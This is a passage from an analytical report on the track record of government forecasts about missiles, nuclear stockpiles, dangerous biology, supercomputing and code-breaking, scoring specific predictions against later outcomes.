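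A stronger defence is that the commission was mainly assessing what the United States could safely assume, and only secondarily predicting dates. If a country can hide its decision, planners should not count on years of warning. The Lexington Institute, another think tank, wrote much later that the findings had "stood the test of time remarkably well", citing a leaked assessment that North Korea could fit a nuclear weapon on a missile. The events of 2017 support this defence more than those of 1998, because North Korea went from new engines to a working ICBM within about a year.

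Thielmann's best argument is that the commission described missile development as steady progress from the Scud, a short-range Soviet missile, to an ICBM, although even advanced countries had suffered long delays. Five years after the report, no emerging missile power had tested a missile with even half the range of an ICBM. He concluded that the commission had been wrong about what these countries intended, how fast they could work, or both.

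The commission wrote that North Korea and Iran were "even now pursuing" missiles to threaten American territory. If that means the five years had already begun, the critics are right about the dates. Defenders can reply that North Korea announced a pause in testing in 1999 and may not have made its real decision until Kim Jong Un took power in December 2011. The 2017 test would then have come five and a half years after the decision, as forecast. But this reply makes the forecast almost impossible to refute, since any arrival date implies a decision about five years earlier. The defenders have a better case on warning, though the United States knew for more than twenty years that North Korea wanted an ICBM and was surprised mainly by the details.

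The forecast affected policy long before anyone could check its accuracy. Thielmann argues that the report and the North Korean launch gave a huge push to national missile defence and to the American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. As with the missile gap, a claim about what an adversary could do influenced policy as if it were a prediction of what the adversary would do.

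### North Korea in 2017

By 2017, U.S. intelligence agencies had gone from overestimating North Korea's progress to underestimating it. The New York Times later reported that they had told the new Trump administration that North Korea was at least four years from being able to hit an American city with a nuclear missile. After North Korea tested the Hwasong-14 in July, The Washington Post reported that the Defense Intelligence Agency now expected the country to have a reliable nuclear-armed ICBM in 2018 instead of 2020. That November, North Korea tested a larger missile with enough range to reach the whole United States.

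The agencies were forecasting a reliable weapon with a nuclear warhead, so a test flight did not by itself prove the earlier date wrong. Outsiders still cannot be sure that North Korea's re-entry vehicles work. But the agencies revised their forecast by two years within weeks of one test, which suggests that they had misjudged the pace. Many of North Korea's earlier long-range launches had failed, but the new missile used a different, more powerful engine, so a forecast based on the earlier failures would have missed the change.

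### Iran's receding date

Since 1999, US forecasts have put an Iranian ICBM anywhere from about five to more than ten years away. In 1999 the intelligence agencies thought Iran could test one between 2005 and 2010. In 2010 the Pentagon told Congress that, with enough foreign help, Iran could probably do so by 2015. In May 2025 the DIA gave the date as 2035. Between 1999 and 2025, the forecast date slipped by roughly one year for every year that passed. Japan's forecasts of when the spread of cancer would be preventable slipped in the same way.

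These forecasts were conditional, so the absence of an Iranian ICBM does not show that each one was false. Iran said for years that it was limiting its missiles to a range of 2,000 kilometres. It may have chosen not to build an ICBM or found the work harder than the agencies expected, and its test flights don't show which. But saying every few years that Iran "could" build one gave policymakers little help in judging whether it was likely to try, which was what they most needed to know.

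The Defense Intelligence Agency's *Golden Dome for America* (2025), a one-page chart supporting a planned missile defence, listed no ICBMs for Iran at the time and 60 in 2035. For North Korea, it listed ten or fewer, rising to 50. The DIA's wording was only that Iran could turn its satellite launchers into a usable ICBM by 2035 if its leaders chose to. The Washington Times (2026) quoted that condition but also reported that Iran "will field" 60. The mistake is easy to make because the chart puts a hypothetical Iranian force in the same column as forces that already exist. Sixty is also a bold forecast for a country that has never tested an ICBM, and it is more than the DIA expected for North Korea, which has been testing them since 2017.

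On 24 February 2026, four days before the war began, President Trump told Congress that Iran was working on missiles that would "soon" reach the United States. The Reuters article *Trump Iranian missile claim unsupported by U.S. intelligence, say sources* (Landay, Pamuk and Slattery, 2026) cited three sources familiar with the intelligence who disputed this. Two said the 2035 assessment had not changed. One said that even with Chinese or North Korean help, Iran would probably need up to eight years to produce an operational ICBM. The sources said there might be newer intelligence they had not seen. David Albright, a former nuclear inspector, told Reuters that Iran could already launch something a very long way but needed much more work on a re-entry vehicle. Secretary of State Marco Rubio was more cautious than Trump, saying Iran was on a path to "one day" having such weapons.

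During the war, Iran reportedly fired two missiles towards the British-American base on Diego Garcia in the Indian Ocean, nearly 4,000 kilometres away. Britain confirmed the report and Iran denied it. One missile reportedly failed and the other was shot down. According to AFP's *Targeting Diego Garcia, Iran sends message about capabilities* (2026), most people had believed that Iran could not strike so far. Markus Schiller, a missile expert interviewed by SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, was not surprised, because Iran's Khorramshahr missile has a stated range of 2,000 kilometres but can carry a very heavy warhead, and it could fly much farther with a light one. A successful flight would have shown that Iran could build missiles that exceed its declared range limit, though the distance was still well short of the 5,500 kilometres at which a missile counts as an ICBM.

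The agencies' March 2026 threat assessment, reprinted in the National Institute for Public Policy's *Documentation* (2026), kept the 2035 date but described Iran's capability as it stood before the American campaign. Bombing has since changed the industrial base the forecast relied on.

### Chinese fighters and an orbital weapon

The 1999 estimate correctly forecast that China would have "tens" of missiles able to reach the United States by 2015. The Pentagon counted 50 to 60 Chinese ICBMs that year. Later forecasts about Chinese technology were less accurate.

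In July 2009 the US defence secretary, Robert Gates, said China was projected to have no fifth-generation fighters by 2020 and only a handful by 2025. He was defending his decision to stop buying the F-22, a stealth fighter of that class. China's J-20 stealth fighter first flew on 11 January 2011, while Gates was visiting Beijing. He acknowledged that China might be further ahead than American intelligence had predicted.

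The J-20's first flight did not disprove the forecast, because a prototype can take ten years to enter service. But China put it into service in 2017, at least three years earlier than forecast, and by 2025 outside estimates of the fleet exceeded 200. The forecast was wrong about both the date and the number, and the error in the number mattered more to an air force planning for 2025.

In October 2021 the Financial Times reported that China had surprised American intelligence that summer by testing a weapon that travelled around the world in low orbit before releasing a glide vehicle, a manoeuvring craft that flies to its target at very high speed. The idea was partly old, since the Soviet Union had deployed a missile in 1969 that could drop a warhead from orbit, and later retired it. Iraq's enrichment programme had also surprised analysts by reviving a method that another country had abandoned.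 If the report was right, the forecasters' mistake was to leave the weapon out. By contrast, the DIA's 2025 chart said China might have scores of orbital missiles with nuclear payloads within a decade, according to The Japan Times.

### Counting Chinese warheads

American forecasts of China's nuclear stockpile were once far too high. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency thought China could have more than 800 warheads by 1994, and that in 1999 it forecast more than 460 by 2020. The Pentagon's estimate for 2020 was in the low 200s. The Pentagon then began publishing projections that China soon exceeded.

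| Pentagon report | Stockpile reported | Projection |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Low 200s | At least double within a decade |
| 2021 | No new figure | Up to 700 by 2027 and 1,000 by 2030 |
| 2022 | More than 400 | About 1,500 by 2035 |
| 2023 | More than 500 | More than 1,000 by 2030 |
| 2024 | More than 600 | More than 1,000 by 2030 |
| 2025 | Low 600s through 2024 | More than 1,000 by 2030 |

The 2020 report projected that China's stockpile would at least double in ten years, but the stockpile roughly doubled in about two. The words "at least" keep the projection technically correct, but anyone who planned for a doubling by 2030 was badly misled. The 1999 forecast of 460 was more than twice the actual figure for 2020, yet the stockpile passed 460 only two or three years later.

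In 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then in charge of American nuclear forces, said that China had "outpaced every previous estimate". Schneider (2026), in *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*, uses the remark to argue that the Pentagon habitually underestimates China's nuclear growth. The claim is fair for the 2020 projection but false for the forecasts of 1984 and 1999, and it may not hold for the later ones. Korda (2026), in *The Pentagon’s (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*, notes that the latest edition of the Pentagon's report, published on 23 December 2025, described slower production, and that the report has not included the projection of 1,500 warheads since 2022.

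Kristensen and colleagues put China's stockpile at about 620 warheads in 2026. To reach 1,000 by the end of 2030, China would have to add about 85 a year, or nearly 110 a year to get there by the beginning of 2030. That is close to its pace between 2020 and 2024, so the Pentagon's forecast is still plausible, but only if production speeds up again. Kristensen and colleagues suspect that the Pentagon simply extended the growth rate of 2019 to 2023. They think China has enough nuclear material for about 1,000 warheads, but would have to produce more material to build many more.

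These projections are harder to check than the Soviet missile estimates because satellites can photograph silos but cannot count warheads in storage. The Pentagon supplies both the forecast and most of the evidence about the outcome. Kristensen and colleagues could reproduce its total of more than 600 Chinese warheads only by assigning up to 160 of them to China's new missile silos. The Pentagon says that China has probably loaded more than 100 of those silos, but Korda's team could not confirm this from commercial satellite images. The Pentagon may have secret sources that settle the matter.

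Observers also disagree about what China wants. Many in Washington think it is racing to match the United States, although even 1,500 warheads would be less than half the American stockpile. Zhang (2026), in *China's Nuclear Buildup*, argues from Chinese sources that whether the force grew or levelled off depended on which country China's leaders saw as their main adversary, and that they once judged the force built against the Soviet Union to be sufficient. If Zhang is right, extrapolating past growth is a poor way to forecast the stockpile, since growth could stop when the leaders decide they have enough to deter the United States.

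## How well have governments forecast dangerous biology?

Governments have forecast biological tools better than biological weapons. Western agencies did not recognise the size of the Soviet weapons programme until people who had helped run it defected. Official warnings about future bioweapons and terrorism were either too vague to score or have not come true in any serious sense. The human genome, by contrast, was sequenced slightly before the official target date. In 2025 an expert panel judged what AI could not yet do with viruses, and within months a laboratory result made it necessary to check the panel's exact wording.

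### The Soviet programme

The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development and production of biological weapons, came into force in 1975. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded its own programme. According to *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, five military facilities and nearly 50 institutes and factories that posed as civilian worked on the weapons. Many of the institutes and factories belonged to Biopreparat, supposedly a pharmaceutical organisation. Two defectors revealed the programme's scale. According to CISSM (2013), a security research centre at the University of Maryland, they were Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute and left in October 1989, and Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, who left in autumn 1992.

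The agencies had detected signs of the programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The American government raised the outbreak publicly the next year, and from 1984 it told Congress that the Soviet Union was breaking the convention. Koblentz (2009), a political scientist who studies biological weapons, thinks Western intelligence on the programme was better than people commonly believe. That is fair about whether a programme existed, but the defectors told Western governments far more about its size and the role of the civilian institutes than they had worked out for themselves.

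Each sign had an innocent explanation. Soviet officials blamed the Sverdlovsk deaths on tainted meat, which some American scientists found plausible, and Russia did not admit the military's part until 1992. A laboratory that studies anthrax for a vaccine looks much like one that studies it for a weapon. Analysts could use satellite images to count missile silos, but not to tell what a factory was growing.

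Western officials also doubted that anyone would want biological weapons. When President Nixon gave up the American ones in 1969, he left the impression that they were uncontrollable and had never worked well, although American tests had shown otherwise. In 1979 a senior British official still called the biological threat "nebulous." Soviet leaders, in turn, wrongly assumed that the United States would not be foolish enough to disarm. Each side assumed that the other thought as it did. American analysts had made the same assumption when they counted Soviet bombers.

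Historians still know more about the programme's size than its purpose. Most of the information comes from former Biopreparat staff, and a National Defense University paper points out that even the managers among them lacked clearance to know about top-level decisions.

The agencies made the opposite mistake over Iraq. In October 2002 they judged that every main part of an Iraqi biological weapons programme was active, and that most parts were larger than before the 1991 war. Koblentz writes that every American allegation about Iraqi biological weapons proved wrong. Much of the case rested on an Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball, who described mobile laboratories and later admitted making them up. Defectors had been right about the Soviet Union, but with so little other evidence about biological weapons, analysts had few ways to check whether a defector was telling the truth.

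### The CIA's 2003 paper

In November 2003 the CIA published *The Darker Bioweapons Future*, a two-page unclassified summary of a workshop that January where outside scientists discussed where biology was heading. The National Academy of Sciences had convened them for the agency, according to Relias Media's *Bioterror science poised to explode in dark future*. The scientists warned that some engineered agents "could be worse than any disease known to man". The CIA (2003) listed kinds of weapon that "may arise over the next decade and beyond", including germs made to resist antibiotics or evade the immune system, gene-therapy tools turned into weapons, and a "stealth" virus that would lie dormant in its victims.

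Nobody is known to have used any of these weapons since, but that does not make the forecast wrong, because "may" gives no probability and "and beyond" sets no end date. If "the next decade" is treated as a firm deadline, almost none of the list came true. One item had also partly happened already, since defectors said Soviet scientists had worked on antibiotic-resistant germs years earlier. The paper was more useful as a list of things to watch than as a forecast, and it did not indicate which item officials should worry about first.

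### A terrorist attack by the end of 2013

Five years later a bipartisan commission did give a date and a rough probability. Congress had set up the Commission on the Prevention of Weapons of Mass Destruction (WMD) Proliferation and Terrorism under two former senators, Bob Graham and Jim Talent. *World at Risk*, its December 2008 report, concluded that "unless the world community acts decisively and with great urgency", terrorists would more likely than not use a WMD somewhere in the world by the end of 2013. The commission also thought terrorists were more likely to obtain and use a biological weapon than a nuclear one.

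The forecast drew criticism at once. Government Technology reported that the commission had spent six months on the work and interviewed more than 250 officials and experts, but the Cato Institute's *Predicting Alarmism* complained that the commission never explained how those interviews led to "more likely than not". According to the Arms Control Association, commissioner Henry Sokolski also publicly criticised the prediction. Even so, in January 2010 the Commission on the Prevention of WMD Proliferation and Terrorism described the forecast as part of a "unanimous threat assessment".

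Whether the commission's 2008 forecast came true depends on what counts as using a weapon of mass destruction (WMD). No terrorist caused mass casualties with a nuclear or biological weapon by the end of 2013, but the commission had written only that somebody would "use" a WMD. In April 2013 a man in Mississippi mailed letters containing ricin, a plant poison that the convention covers, to President Obama and a senator. The letters hurt nobody. The same month, two brothers bombed the Boston Marathon, and prosecutors charged the survivor with using a weapon of mass destruction, because American criminal law includes ordinary bombs in that term. The forecast came true under that legal definition, but few readers in 2008 would have understood it that way, since the commission was writing about nuclear and biological attacks.

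On the ordinary reading, the event did not happen. This is weaker evidence against the commission than it seems, because if "more likely than not" meant 60 per cent, there was still a 40 per cent chance that five years would pass without the event. A sceptic who had said 5 per cent would have scored better, though, with a Brier score of 0.0025 against the commission's 0.36.

The absence of an attack by the end of 2013 favours the sceptic. Its probability was 40 per cent if the commission was right and 95 per cent if the sceptic was, so someone who thought them equally credible in 2008 should have given the sceptic about a 70 per cent chance of being right in 2014. If the annual risk had stayed the same after 2013, the chance of reaching the end of 2025 without an attack would have been about 4 per cent on the commission's figure and 84 per cent on the sceptic's. The commission did not forecast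 beyond 2013, but anyone who still held its view would have to explain 17 years without an attack.

Pooling such a forecast with similar ones is another way to test it. Graham Allison, who sat on the commission, wrote in 2004 that a nuclear terrorist attack on the United States within a decade was more likely than not. That decade also passed without an attack. Two forecasts are too few to measure calibration, particularly when Allison had a part in both, but both erred in the same direction.

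The commission's own later reports make it hard to defend the forecast by arguing that the world met the condition and acted. Its follow-up was titled *The Clock Is Ticking*, and its January 2010 report card gave the government an F for its ability to respond quickly to a biological attack. If the necessary action did come, it came late. Without such evidence, the condition would make the forecast impossible to refute, because any quiet period could count as proof that somebody acted urgently enough.

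### Genomes and gene editing

Forecasts of biological tools have a better record, partly because the forecasters often funded the tools. The United States launched the Human Genome Project in 1990 with a plan to read the human genetic sequence by 2005. In 1998, after a private company announced that it would finish first, the project moved its target to 2003. It declared the sequence complete in April 2003, two years ahead of the original target. Under Fye and colleagues' window rule, the original forecast would easily count as a success.

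The 2003 sequence still had gaps, however, because the machines of the time could not sequence about 8 per cent of the genome. An international team did not publish the missing part until 2022, so the project was 17 years late if the original goal is read literally. The scientists running it had defined "complete" in a way that existing technology could satisfy, which was sensible management but made their forecast easier to meet.

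Sequencing costs were harder to forecast. In 2001 a human genome cost about $95 million to sequence. If the cost had then halved every two years, as computing costs roughly did, it would still have been about $740,000 in 2015. It was actually under $1,500, some 500 times lower, because new kinds of sequencing machine arrived from about 2008. Trend methods have done better than expert opinion in most of the scoring studies, but a trend borrowed from computing would have failed badly here. The American genome institute's target was closer. In 2004 the institute began funding research towards a $1,000 genome, which it hoped to see in about ten years. A manufacturer announced one in January 2014, though the institute's own figures stayed slightly above $1,000 for several more years.

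Intelligence agencies took up the subject later. In February 2016 the annual threat assessment listed genome editing in its section on weapons of mass destruction, less than four years after scientists had published the CRISPR editing method. The agencies judged that research in countries with looser rules or different ethics "probably increases the risk" of harmful biological products. They also mentioned worries about inheritable changes to human embryos. In November 2018 a Chinese scientist, He Jiankui, announced the birth of twins whose genomes he had edited as embryos. The agencies deserve some credit for raising that concern, although biologists had raised it first. Nobody is known to have used genome editing to make a weapon, and a claim that a risk has "probably" increased is too vague to score.

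*Biodefense in the Age of Synthetic Biology*, a 2018 National Academies report for the Defense Department, ranked the dangers of synthetic biology. The committee judged each capability by how usable the technology was, how well the result would work as a weapon, what skills and resources an attacker would need, and how far defences could limit the harm. Its top concerns were re-creating known viruses, making existing bacteria more dangerous, and making harmful chemicals inside the body. It ranked creating wholly new pathogens near the bottom because nobody knew enough to design one.

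The ranking gave no dates, so its timing can't be checked, but later events can support or weaken its order. In early 2020 a Swiss laboratory re-created the Covid-19 virus from its published sequence within weeks, for research on the disease. This supports the committee's view that re-creating a known virus was already practical. Seven years after the ranking, AI models began to write genomes, which tested the committee's judgement about new pathogens.

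### What AI could not do with viruses

In 2025 a second committee, also sponsored by the Defense Department, examined whether AI design tools could help someone make a biological weapon. Its report, the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), gives the main finding in several forms. The formal conclusion is that AI tools could not be used to design from scratch, and then build, agents that spread and have "epidemic or pandemic potential". In the summary, the committee wrote more broadly that no available tool could "design a virus de novo" (from scratch) and that no datasets for training such a tool "are known to exist". In the Academies' news release of 14 March 2025, *AI Tools Can Enhance U.S. Biosecurity*, Fuller (2025) wrote that no tool could design "a completely new virus".

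That September, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a Californian research organisation, posted *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models*. They had used AI models trained on DNA, much as chatbots are trained on text, to write whole genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect only bacteria. They based the designs on a harmless, well-studied natural virus. Science published the study the following August, when Zimmer (2026) reported in The New York Times that 16 of the 285 designs they built had worked. Some multiplied faster than the natural virus. According to the Arc Institute's *How We Built the First AI-Generated Genomes* (2025), each of the 16 differed from its nearest natural relative by 67 to 392 mutations, and one was different enough to count as a new species under some definitions.

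| Claim in March 2025 | Result by September 2025 |
|---|---|
| AI tools cannot be used to design and build agents with epidemic or pandemic potential | Stands, since the new viruses infect only bacteria |
| No available tool can design a virus from scratch | Stands if "from scratch" rules out a natural template, otherwise fails |
| No tool can design "a completely new virus" | Arguable, because the designs were new but closely related to natural viruses |
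| No known datasets can train such a tool | Fails for viruses of bacteria |

The bacteriophages do not contradict the first claim, which answered the question the Defense Department cared about most. Whether they contradict the second depends on what "de novo" means. Elsewhere in the report, the National Academies committee explained it as design "without a preexisting example", and by that definition the claim still holds. Oliver Crook, a protein chemist at Oxford, told Zimmer that the viruses were not radically new, and Scientific American's *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. Should they be?* described them as more than 90 per cent similar to existing ones. Reviewers of the preprint wanted a comparison with simpler design methods because they could not tell how much the AI had contributed without one.

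The committee's claim about data is harder to defend. It had reasoned that a useful dataset must link each sequence to what the virus does, such as how easily it spreads. That may well be true of a dangerous human virus, but training on existing collections of natural genomes was enough for the models to make working viruses in this family.

The committee had also ruled out one route more firmly than the others, writing that building a working virus from the bottom up with protein design models was "far beyond the capabilities of existing tools". The researchers instead used models that write DNA for the whole genome. American analysts had made a similar mistake about the material for China's first bomb, but the committee had less excuse for overlooking the alternative because its own report included an appendix on genome models. In that appendix, *Mapping the Landscape of AI-Enabled Biological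 Design*, Hie (2025), who later co-authored the virus study, thought these models could make progress "at multiple levels of biological complexity".

Most of what the researchers needed already existed when the committee wrote that no available tool had the capability. The Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025) dates the release of Evo 2, one of the two models they used, to 19 February, more than three weeks before the Academies' news release. The researchers trained the models further before designing the viruses, so the released version might not have been able to do the work alone. The committee could see what people had demonstrated with the tools, which was less than the tools could do with more work.

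The verdict was therefore narrower than it looked, and one of the claims supporting it was wrong. The committee described the tools "currently" available, so strictly its verdict was not a forecast. Officials deciding what to regulate would still have read it as a guide to the next year or two, and the summary's wording encouraged a broad reading. In February 2026, five months after the preprint, the University of Virginia blog post *AI-Enabled Biological Design and the Risks of Synthetic Biology* still said that no AI tool could design a novel working virus from scratch.

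Experts drew different lessons from the result. Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University, quoted in CIDRAP's *AI-created bacteriophage overcame resistant bacterial strains*, wrote that the ability to compose viral genomes with AI "now exists". Two vaccine and public health engineers stressed in Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace* that the study does not show that AI can design a pandemic virus. Both statements are correct. Designing a pandemic virus would be much harder than composing a viral genome, because Evo's developers trained it without viruses that infect humans, animals or plants, and a pandemic virus must also spread between people and overcome their immunity.

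The committee expected its verdict to become outdated, and it advised the government to set triggers in advance. For example, if a model could "predictably generate a novel replication-competent virus", officials should assess the risk of weapons. The committee gave no number for "predictably", so it is unclear whether 16 successes in 285 attempts would qualify. Allison Berke, an engineer at the RAND Corporation, told Scientific American that researchers do not have a good sense of how long it would take to get from the first signs of an ability to design viruses to the full ability, such as whether it would take a year or six months.

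## How well have governments forecast computing and code-breaking?

American agencies have usually identified what would hold computing back but gotten the dates wrong. Their first target date for a new class of supercomputer was four years too early, and their limits on computer exports went out of date within a year or two. The federal standards agency retired a common length of encryption key at the end of 2013, and almost thirteen years later nobody is known to have factored a key of that length. Forecasts about information technology have scored better than most, and these cases are a good test of that finding because engineers publish dated speeds and records.

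### A billion billion operations a second

In 2007 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, asked the computer scientist Peter Kogge to lead a panel on what technologies engineers would need by 2015 to build an exascale supercomputer, one that performs a billion billion operations a second. Kogge wrote in IEEE Spectrum (2011) that this schedule allowed half the time the previous thousandfold advance had taken.

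The panel reported in 2008 that the main obstacles were power, memory, coordinating huge numbers of simultaneous operations, and handling constant component failures. Power was the largest obstacle. The panel's best design would have drawn 67 megawatts, more than three times the 20 megawatts DARPA had in mind. Kogge concluded that a practical machine could not be built by 2015, and perhaps not in the foreseeable future.

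The US Energy Department, which buys the largest American supercomputers, was more hopeful. *Exascale Computing Technology Challenges*, a 2010 paper from its laboratories, assumed that a machine capable of one exaflop (a billion billion operations a second) would be delivered in 2018, cost under $200 million and draw under 20 megawatts. The department later pushed the date back to 2023, then brought it forward to 2021. Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, reached a measured speed of 1.1 exaflops in May 2022.

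| Forecast or plan | Date | Power | Timing error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA panel, 2008 | Not by 2015 | 67 MW | None |
| Energy Department laboratories, 2010 | 2018 | Under 20 MW | Plus 4 years |
| Energy Department, mid-2010s | 2023 | 20 to 30 MW | Minus 1 year |
| Energy Department, from late 2016 | 2021 | 20 to 30 MW | Plus 1 year |
| Frontier | May 2022 | 21 MW | |

The 2018 date roughly fit the trend. A machine first reached a trillion operations a second in late 1996, and a thousand trillion in 2008. At that pace, the next thousandfold increase would have come in 2019 or 2020. The trend then slowed, for the reason the DARPA panel had given.

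Frontier used about 19 megawatts per exaflops, almost exactly the 2010 figure, but cost about $600 million, three times the 2010 limit. The power forecast looks better than it was because the department made the power limit a condition of purchase and let the date and price slip until manufacturers could meet it. The DARPA panel was right about the obstacle but too pessimistic about how long it would last. Frontier does most of its arithmetic on graphics processors, whose improvement was funded by sales for games and AI. Kogge and Resnick (2014), in *Yearly Update*, warned that supercomputer designs had changed greatly in a decade and would very probably change again.

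Frontier was the first machine to pass the mark publicly, but two Chinese computers reportedly passed it in 2021. Their operators did not submit results to the international ranking.

### Which computers could the United States keep to itself?

An export limit on computers is useful only if other countries cannot soon get the same speed elsewhere, so setting one requires a forecast. American rules measured speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). When President Clinton took office in 1993, the rules defined a supercomputer as anything above 195 MTOPS. Two years later, personal computers sold in shops ran at 200 to 250. The government had raised the licensing limit for most destinations to 500 in February 1994, but by early 1995 computers were overtaking that too. Officials had reason to expect this, because an appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground*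 (1991) had already called fixed thresholds for supercomputers obsolete.

The government turned to Stanford University for help. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995) argued that controls can work only if a military problem needs a fast computer, a hostile country has the skill to work on that problem, and some feature of the computer lets a government control who gets one. Governments can control a large machine that the maker's engineers must install, but not a small one that dealers sell by the thousand and buyers can speed up by adding processors. A sensible limit therefore lies above the speed of the fastest computer that governments cannot control and below the speed that the military problems require. The speed of the fastest computer that governments cannot control rises every year, so whoever sets the limit has to forecast it.

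Clinton loosened the controls in October 1995, largely on the basis of this study. The limit for civilian buyers in a group of countries that included China, Russia and India became 7,000 MTOPS. By January 2002 it had risen to 190,000, doubling about every 16 months.

Critics feared that other countries would use the computers to design nuclear weapons, and in 1996 an American company sold several to a Russian weapons laboratory. GAO reviewed the decision, and the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs held a hearing on its report. The auditors complained that the Stanford study had offered too little evidence that these computers could not be controlled. The criticism was fair, but the study's main conclusion held up. A follow-up by Goodman, Wolcott and Patrick Homer, which the Commerce Department and the Pentagon released jointly, described the technology as "evolving at an astounding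 rate". The rising limits are imperfect evidence of what the government could no longer control, however, because computer makers lobbied for them and they also reflect what the government was willing to allow.

### Retiring a key before anyone breaks it

RSA is a method of encrypting messages and signing documents. The public part of an RSA key contains a very large number, the product of two secret primes, and anyone who can factor that number can work out the private part. The more bits the number has, the harder it is to factor. In 1991, according to Scientific American, the company that sold RSA published a list of such numbers as a challenge, and progress through the list has been the public measure of code-breaking ever since.

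NIST, the US standards agency, advised in 2005 that federal users should stop relying on 1024-bit keys after 2010. Many were not ready, so it gave them until the end of 2013. The advice looked reasonable at the time. Researchers factored a 512-bit number in 1999 and a 768-bit number in 2009, and at that pace they would have reached 1024 bits in about 2020. After three research groups factored a special 307-digit number, researchers described 1024-bit keys as the next hurdle in Campus Technology's *Researchers Step Closer to Cracking RSA Encryption* (2007).

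They were still the next challenge in 2026. The work needed to factor a number *N* by the best general method grows roughly as exp(1.923 × (ln *N*)^(1/3) × (ln ln *N*)^(2/3)). The exponent is 56.7 for 896 bits and 60.1 for 1024 bits, so the longer number takes about e^3.4, or 30, times as much work. The table applies the formula to other lengths.

| Length in bits | First known factoring | Estimated work (896 bits = 1) |
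|---|---|---|
| 512 | August 1999 | 0.000004 |
| 768 | December 2009 | 0.02 |
| 829 | February 2020 | 0.15 |
| 862 | 3 September 2026 | 0.4 |
| 896 | 19 September 2026 | 1 |
| 1024 | None | 30 |
| 2048 | None | 35 billion |

The 829-bit record stood for more than six years, then was surpassed twice in 16 days. Eric Lu, of the software company Cognition, factored the 862-bit number. Weis, an Anthropic researcher, factored the 896-bit one with Claude, Anthropic's AI model (Weis, 2026, *RSA-896*), using idle graphics processors (Ivezic, 2026, *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*). The underlying mathematics had not changed, but AI agents did the laborious engineering that few people had bothered with. The long pause before 2026 was therefore partly due to a lack of interest. A forecaster extrapolating from public records would have missed this, and would not have known about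 records that intelligence agencies keep secret.

Attackers can sometimes forge RSA signatures without factoring the key. In September 2026, *Entries Tagged "RSA"* (Schneier, 2026) discussed researchers who had forged 1024-bit signatures using 1,380 years of processor time, spread over five months. The idea dated from 2007 and worked only on signatures without padding, the extra formatting that normal use adds. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that in November the agents, working with cryptographers, cut the cost of forging 1024-bit signatures and found a cheaper way to factor the keys. Keys of 2048 bits remained secure.

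On the public evidence, 2013 was at least thirteen years too early as a forecast of when somebody would break a 1024-bit key. But it looks about right as a deadline to stop using such keys, because a message encrypted with one in 2013 that had to stay secret for twenty years would now be in danger.

The alternative is to wait until keys of a given length are broken before retiring them. McPherrin (2026), in *I've factored the RSA keys of a Certificate Authority…*, found that the Netscape browser began trusting two 512-bit keys from a Canadian company in March 1999, months before a number of that length was factored. Netscape did not remove them until 2002.

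### The machine that nobody has built

A large quantum computer could factor RSA numbers of any practical length, using a method that the mathematician Peter Shor published in 1994. In 2019 a National Academies committee judged that, given recent progress, it would be "highly unexpected" for anyone to build one within a decade that could break 2048-bit RSA. That forecast runs until about 2029, so it is too early to score. Estimates of how many physical quantum bits (qubits) such a machine would need have since fallen sharply.

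| Date of estimate | Qubits needed to break 2048-bit RSA |
|---|---|
| 2012 | 1 billion |
| 2019 | 20 million |
| May 2025 | Under 1 million |
| February 2026 | 100,000 |
| Later in 2026 | 10,000 |

The first two figures come from Google's *Tracking the Cost of Quantum Factoring*, the third from The Quantum Insider's *Google Researcher Lowers Quantum Bar to Crack RSA Encryption* (2025) and the last two from Physics World's *New findings shorten the road to cryptographically relevant quantum computers*. The estimated number of qubits needed fell 2,000-fold in about seven years, mostly because of better algorithms and error correction. The estimates are not fully comparable, because different teams assume different hardware and running times. Even so, anyone in 2019 who compared the growth of real machines with a fixed target of 20 million qubits would have expected a much longer wait than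 now seems likely.

Results from real machines support the committee. The largest number a quantum computer has factored with Shor's method is 21, according to the anonymous tracking site *Is RSA broken? (2026)*. The 2025 design would have to run for five days without stopping, which no existing machine can do.

Official deadlines have moved much faster than quantum hardware has advanced. In May 2022 President Biden ordered sensitive federal systems to move by 2035 to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers, according to the law firm Skadden (2026). NIST's draft plan would discourage 2048-bit RSA after 2030 and forbid it after 2035. President Trump's order of June 2026 brought the deadline for the most valuable federal systems forward to the end of 2030 for exchanging keys and the end of 2031 for signatures, according to Traders Union's *U.S. sets post-quantum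 migration deadlines for federal systems through 2031*. On 1 October the NSA (2026), the US government's code-making and code-breaking agency, said that new commercial equipment for national security systems must support the new methods from 2027.

### Why a cautious deadline can be right when the forecast is wrong

The 2019 committee still advised governments to give post-quantum cryptography priority even if a code-breaking machine was more than a decade away, because such a machine would do great harm and switching to new cryptography would be slow.

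An agency can think a break very unlikely by 2030 and still be right to set 2030 as its deadline. If *p* is the chance that somebody breaks the old system before a later deadline, *L* the loss that would follow and *C* the extra cost of moving early, then moving early is worthwhile whenever *p* × *L* is greater than *C*. At a 5 per cent chance, it is worthwhile if the loss would be more than 20 times the extra cost. If no break comes, that does not show the deadline was a mistake.

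Some data must also stay secret for years. Under a rule proposed by the cryptographer Michele Mosca, data that must stay secret for *x* years, in a system that takes *y* years to move to new encryption, is at risk when *x* + *y* exceeds the number of years until the current encryption can be broken. An agency that starts in 2026, takes five years to change over and needs ten years of secrecy is safe only if the break comes after 2041. The White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026) gives this as a reason for urgency, since adversaries may be collecting encrypted data now to read later.

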